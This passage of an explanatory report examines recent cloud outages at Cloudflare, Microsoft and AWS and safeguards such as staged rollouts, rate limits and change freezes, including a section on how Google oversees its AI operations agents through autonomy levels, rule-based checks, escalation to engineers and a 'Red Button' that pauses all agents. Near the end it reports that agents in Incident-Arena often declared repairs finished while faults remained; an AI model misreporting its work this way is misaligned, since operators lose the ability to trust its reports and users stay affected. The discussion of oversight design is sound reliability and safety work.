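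Detection took three minutes in both outages, but the December one was shorter because engineers found and reversed the change sooner. The two reports suggest several reasons for this. In December, people had changed a setting by hand, and errors followed within a minute. In November, the first errors appeared 23 minutes after the change in permissions, and the harmful file came from an automatic process that nobody was watching. The December failure was also constant, whereas the November one came and went and looked like an attack. Finally, the December error message named the rules module and the missing "execute" field, which pointed almost directly to the setting.

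The reversal was also simpler because engineers only had to send the old setting through the same fast system. In November, they first had to stop the production of bad files and test an old one.

Even so, 21 minutes passed between the alerts and the reversal. Cloudflare says it identified the problem shortly after the change but doesn't break down the 21 minutes. It later acknowledged in *Code Orange* that its security systems had again kept staff from tools they needed. Engineers with immediate access might have ended the outage in about ten minutes.

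As in the previous outage, a single setting had reached the entire network before anyone could see what it did. Cloudflare was already working on staged rollout for settings but had not finished. After the November outage, Prince had also promised more global kill switches, but a kill switch caused the December outage. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Lorin Hochstein remains a "huge fan" of kill switches but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create failures nobody foresaw. He also warns against concluding from two outages in a month that Cloudflare was getting worse. If a company has 12 outages a year at random times, at least one month will almost certainly contain two or more.

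### Designs that limit harm while people think

In a staged rollout, a change goes to a small share of servers first, and software checks their health before the change goes further. If errors rise, the software reverses the change automatically. Cloudflare already released programs this way, starting with its own employees' traffic and then free customers. By spring 2026, it had built a system called Snapstone that does the same for settings, and most internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly.

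Staged rollout protects users only if the fault appears before the last stage. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which carries traffic to customers' websites, had an outage of nearly nine hours on 29 October 2025, according to InfoQ (2025). Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that the harmful configuration had passed through every stage. Each server loaded it successfully and reported that it was healthy, then crashed later while clearing away old data. A full rollout took only five to ten minutes, so the configuration was everywhere before the crashes began.

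Microsoft now makes servers finish all this work before they report success, so a bad configuration should show up within ten seconds. It has also added stages and lengthened the waits between them, and a customer's change takes about 45 minutes to spread.

Another safeguard is to let a system keep running on its last good settings when new ones are missing or broken. On 30 September 2026, some Azure gateways, which link customers' networks to the cloud, could not get their settings from an overloaded control plane. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded saved copies and reconnected by themselves. Engineers worked out what had overloaded the control plane more than an hour later.

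But the saved copy has to be good. In the Front Door outage, the bad configuration had passed its checks, so software had recorded it as the new "last known good" version. The crashes also brought down the process that controlled each server, and reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about 4.5 hours. Microsoft has since changed the servers so they keep handling traffic when this process crashes. It also planned to give every server a separate process, called Food Taster, that loads each new configuration first and handles no customer traffic.

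Old settings also become less accurate over time. Yesterday's list of bot traits will miss new bots, though most website owners would prefer that to being offline. If no usable settings remain, engineers need to have decided in advance whether the system should let requests through unchecked or block them. Letting them through may suit a bot filter, but it would be dangerous for a program that checks who may read medical records.

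Rate limits restrict how much an automated system can change in a given time. A Cloudflare outage in February 2026 shows what can happen without them. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet. Engineers had automated the removal of blocks that customers no longer wanted. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the new clean-up task requested the blocks awaiting deletion but left out a value, so the server returned every block and the task started deleting them all.

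The task removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes, or 22 a minute, before an engineer stopped it. At that pace it would have removed the rest within another two and a half hours. A limit of ten an hour would have kept at least 1,090 of the lost blocks in place. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. Such a limit can also block a large change that is necessary. For example, AWS's planned cap on how much capacity its load balancers may remove could keep broken machines in service if many really failed at once.

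### Google's controls on AI agents

Google applies these ideas to the AI agents that work on its live systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy. At Level 0, people do everything. At Level 1, software investigates and people act. At Level 2, an agent can carry out a repair once a person approves it, and at Level 3, it can act alone in specific, well-understood situations. At Level 4, an agent would manage an unfamiliar incident from start to finish, trying other repairs if the first failed. Google's main agent, AI Operator, works at Level 3 for minor incidents and at Level 2 for critical operations.

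Agents have to earn promotion by performing well in tests on past incidents. If an agent wants to move traffic out of a group of machines, the separate control program that makes changes on its behalf handles the request in three steps:

1. The agent picks an action from an approved list, and the control program turns the request into a definite plan.
2. The program does a dry run and checks that an incident is open, that the plan does not clash with another action under way, and that the remaining machines have enough capacity.
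3. If the risk is unusually high or the system is behaving strangely, the program lowers the request from Level 3 to Level 2 and asks an engineer to approve it.

The third step matters because the same action can be safe at one time and dangerous at another. For example, moving traffic may be harmless at night but cause an overload at the busiest hour. The checks follow fixed rules, so an agent cannot pass them by giving a persuasive explanation.

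Engineers also have a "Red Button" that lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw Level 3 permissions from all agents at once. An overseer who suspects that an agent is causing damage can stop them all without first finding out which one is at fault.

Both safeguards could cause trouble in a large outage. Almost every part of the system is then behaving strangely, so the control program may send engineers many requests when they are busiest. Thirty requests at two minutes each would take one engineer an hour, and a tired engineer may start approving them unread. Google expects people who review too much AI-written code to do the same.

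The Red Button stops actions without reversing them. An agent that had moved traffic away to restart some machines might be paused before it could move the traffic back. The overseer would need the agents' records to find unfinished work like this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often engineers have pressed the button or how quickly it takes effect.

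### When stopping or reversing does harm

Reversing a release gets riskier as changes accumulate, because returning to the last good version removes every change made since then, including repairs and security patches. Google calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change). If one change in 20 is a repair that users now depend on, undoing ten changes has a 40 percent chance of removing at least one such repair (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and undoing 60 has a 95 percent chance.

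Google's engineers want to avoid this with feature flags, switches that turn off one piece of code and leave the rest alone. Cloudflare's December outage is a reason to test each switch on every kind of feature it might have to disable.

Other damage continues after the action that caused it has stopped. In February, Cloudflare's engineers ended the faulty clean-up task at 18:46, but customers' addresses were not all back until 23:03. About 800 blocks of addresses had only been withdrawn, so Cloudflare or the customers could announce them again. For about 300 others, the task had also deleted the settings connecting them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to resend those settings to every machine on the network. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, although their timeline covers an hour less.

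Hochstein (2026) writes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that clean-up is inherently dangerous because engineers can rarely be completely sure that nobody is using what they delete, but that leaving everything in place also has risks. A company can make many deletions reversible by disabling an item first and erasing it some days later. This delay does not help with data that has already leaked or a message that someone has already read.

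Pausing automation leaves its work to people, who may be unable to do it. AWS was right to switch off the DNS automation that had caused its October 2025 outage, since the same fault could have struck other regions. But AWS says that services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. If a region had 300,000 and one in 1,000 needed a change each hour, engineers would have to make a correct change every 12 seconds. AWS also left its load balancers without automatic failover for four and a half hours. A person would have had to respond to any real failure in a data centre during that time.

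After someone presses the Red Button, people or simpler automation must keep the services running. This is awkward for Google, whose engineers see little point in preserving manual skills that can't keep up with the work. A company could prepare by deciding which tasks can safely wait, for how long, and who can perform the others. It could then pause the agents for an hour on a quiet day to test the plan. Cloudflare rehearsed something similar in April 2026, when more than 200 employees practised using the backup access it had created for 18 important services.

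Early action can also destroy evidence. A restart erases what a program held in memory, including the queue that might have shown how an overload developed. If responders restart machines, add capacity and reverse a release within the same few minutes, they may never learn which action helped, and the fault may return. Where possible, they can take one failing machine out of service and leave it untouched while they restart the others. Saving the evidence is usually worth a delay of a minute or two, but not a long delay while users are suffering, or even a minute if an agent is deleting data.

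### Faster repair or slower change?

Google expects AI to multiply the number of changes and wants faster repairs to match. Besides feature flags, its engineers propose "AI-assisted fix-forward", in which AI writes and deploys a small patch for the fault and leaves other changes in place. They also want faster health checks in staged rollouts.

A patch keeps the good changes in a release, but it gives up the main advantage of a generic mitigation. Responders can reverse a release when they know only that it is probably to blame, whereas a person or an AI system has to know what is wrong with the code to write a patch. In Incident-Arena, agents often declared a repair finished when a fault remained. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no results for fix-forward. For now, fix-forward seems best suited to cases where responders have already stopped the harm another way and have time to test the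 patch.

The case for slowing down is strongest right after an outage. Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network after its 5 December outage, and Microsoft blocked changes to Front Door for a week. But a freeze also delays repairs, and the postponed work still has to be done eventually. The Azure gateway outage of September 2026 began when a temporary freeze on updates expired and many updates resumed at once. Pausing them again helped only partly. The outage ended after 5 hours 45 minutes, when engineers reversed an earlier change that had slowed the control plane.

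Long gaps between releases can cause faults too. In March 2022, Google engineers removed a database field that the latest code no longer used. One part of the payment system was released infrequently and still ran older code, so customers could not complete purchases. Walcer and colleagues recommend frequent, well-tested releases for this reason.

Companies can instead make the same number of changes but let each one spread more slowly. This also has a cost, because more changes are then in progress at any moment:

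changes in progress = changes per hour × hours each change takes to spread

With six changes an hour and a 45-minute rollout, an average of 4.5 changes are in progress at once. If AI quadruples the rate, the average rises to 18, and responders have more possible causes to check when an alarm sounds. They can narrow the list by checking which change has reached exactly the machines that are failing. This no longer works once every change has reached every machine. Gergely Orosz doesn't recommend staged configuration for small companies that need to develop their products quickly, because it takes a lot of work to build and slows every deployment.

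The outages suggest that large operators should roll out changes more slowly rather than freeze them or rely on fast repair. A slower rollout would probably have confined Cloudflare's November and December faults to a small share of traffic, and it limits damage even when nobody understands the fault. Cloudflare had reported no further outage of its own network in the eight months to late October 2026, but that is too short a period to prove much. Automated repair is a useful supplement when its actions are limited and easy to reverse. A company should also make fewer changes if its responders can no longer tell which one caused the harm, or can't undo it without undoing dozens of others.

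Security patches are the hardest changes to roll out gradually, since attackers may already be exploiting the flaw. But even an urgent change can usually run on 1 percent of servers for five minutes before it reaches the rest. In December, Cloudflare's alarms went off after only three minutes, although they might have taken longer if so few machines had been producing errors.
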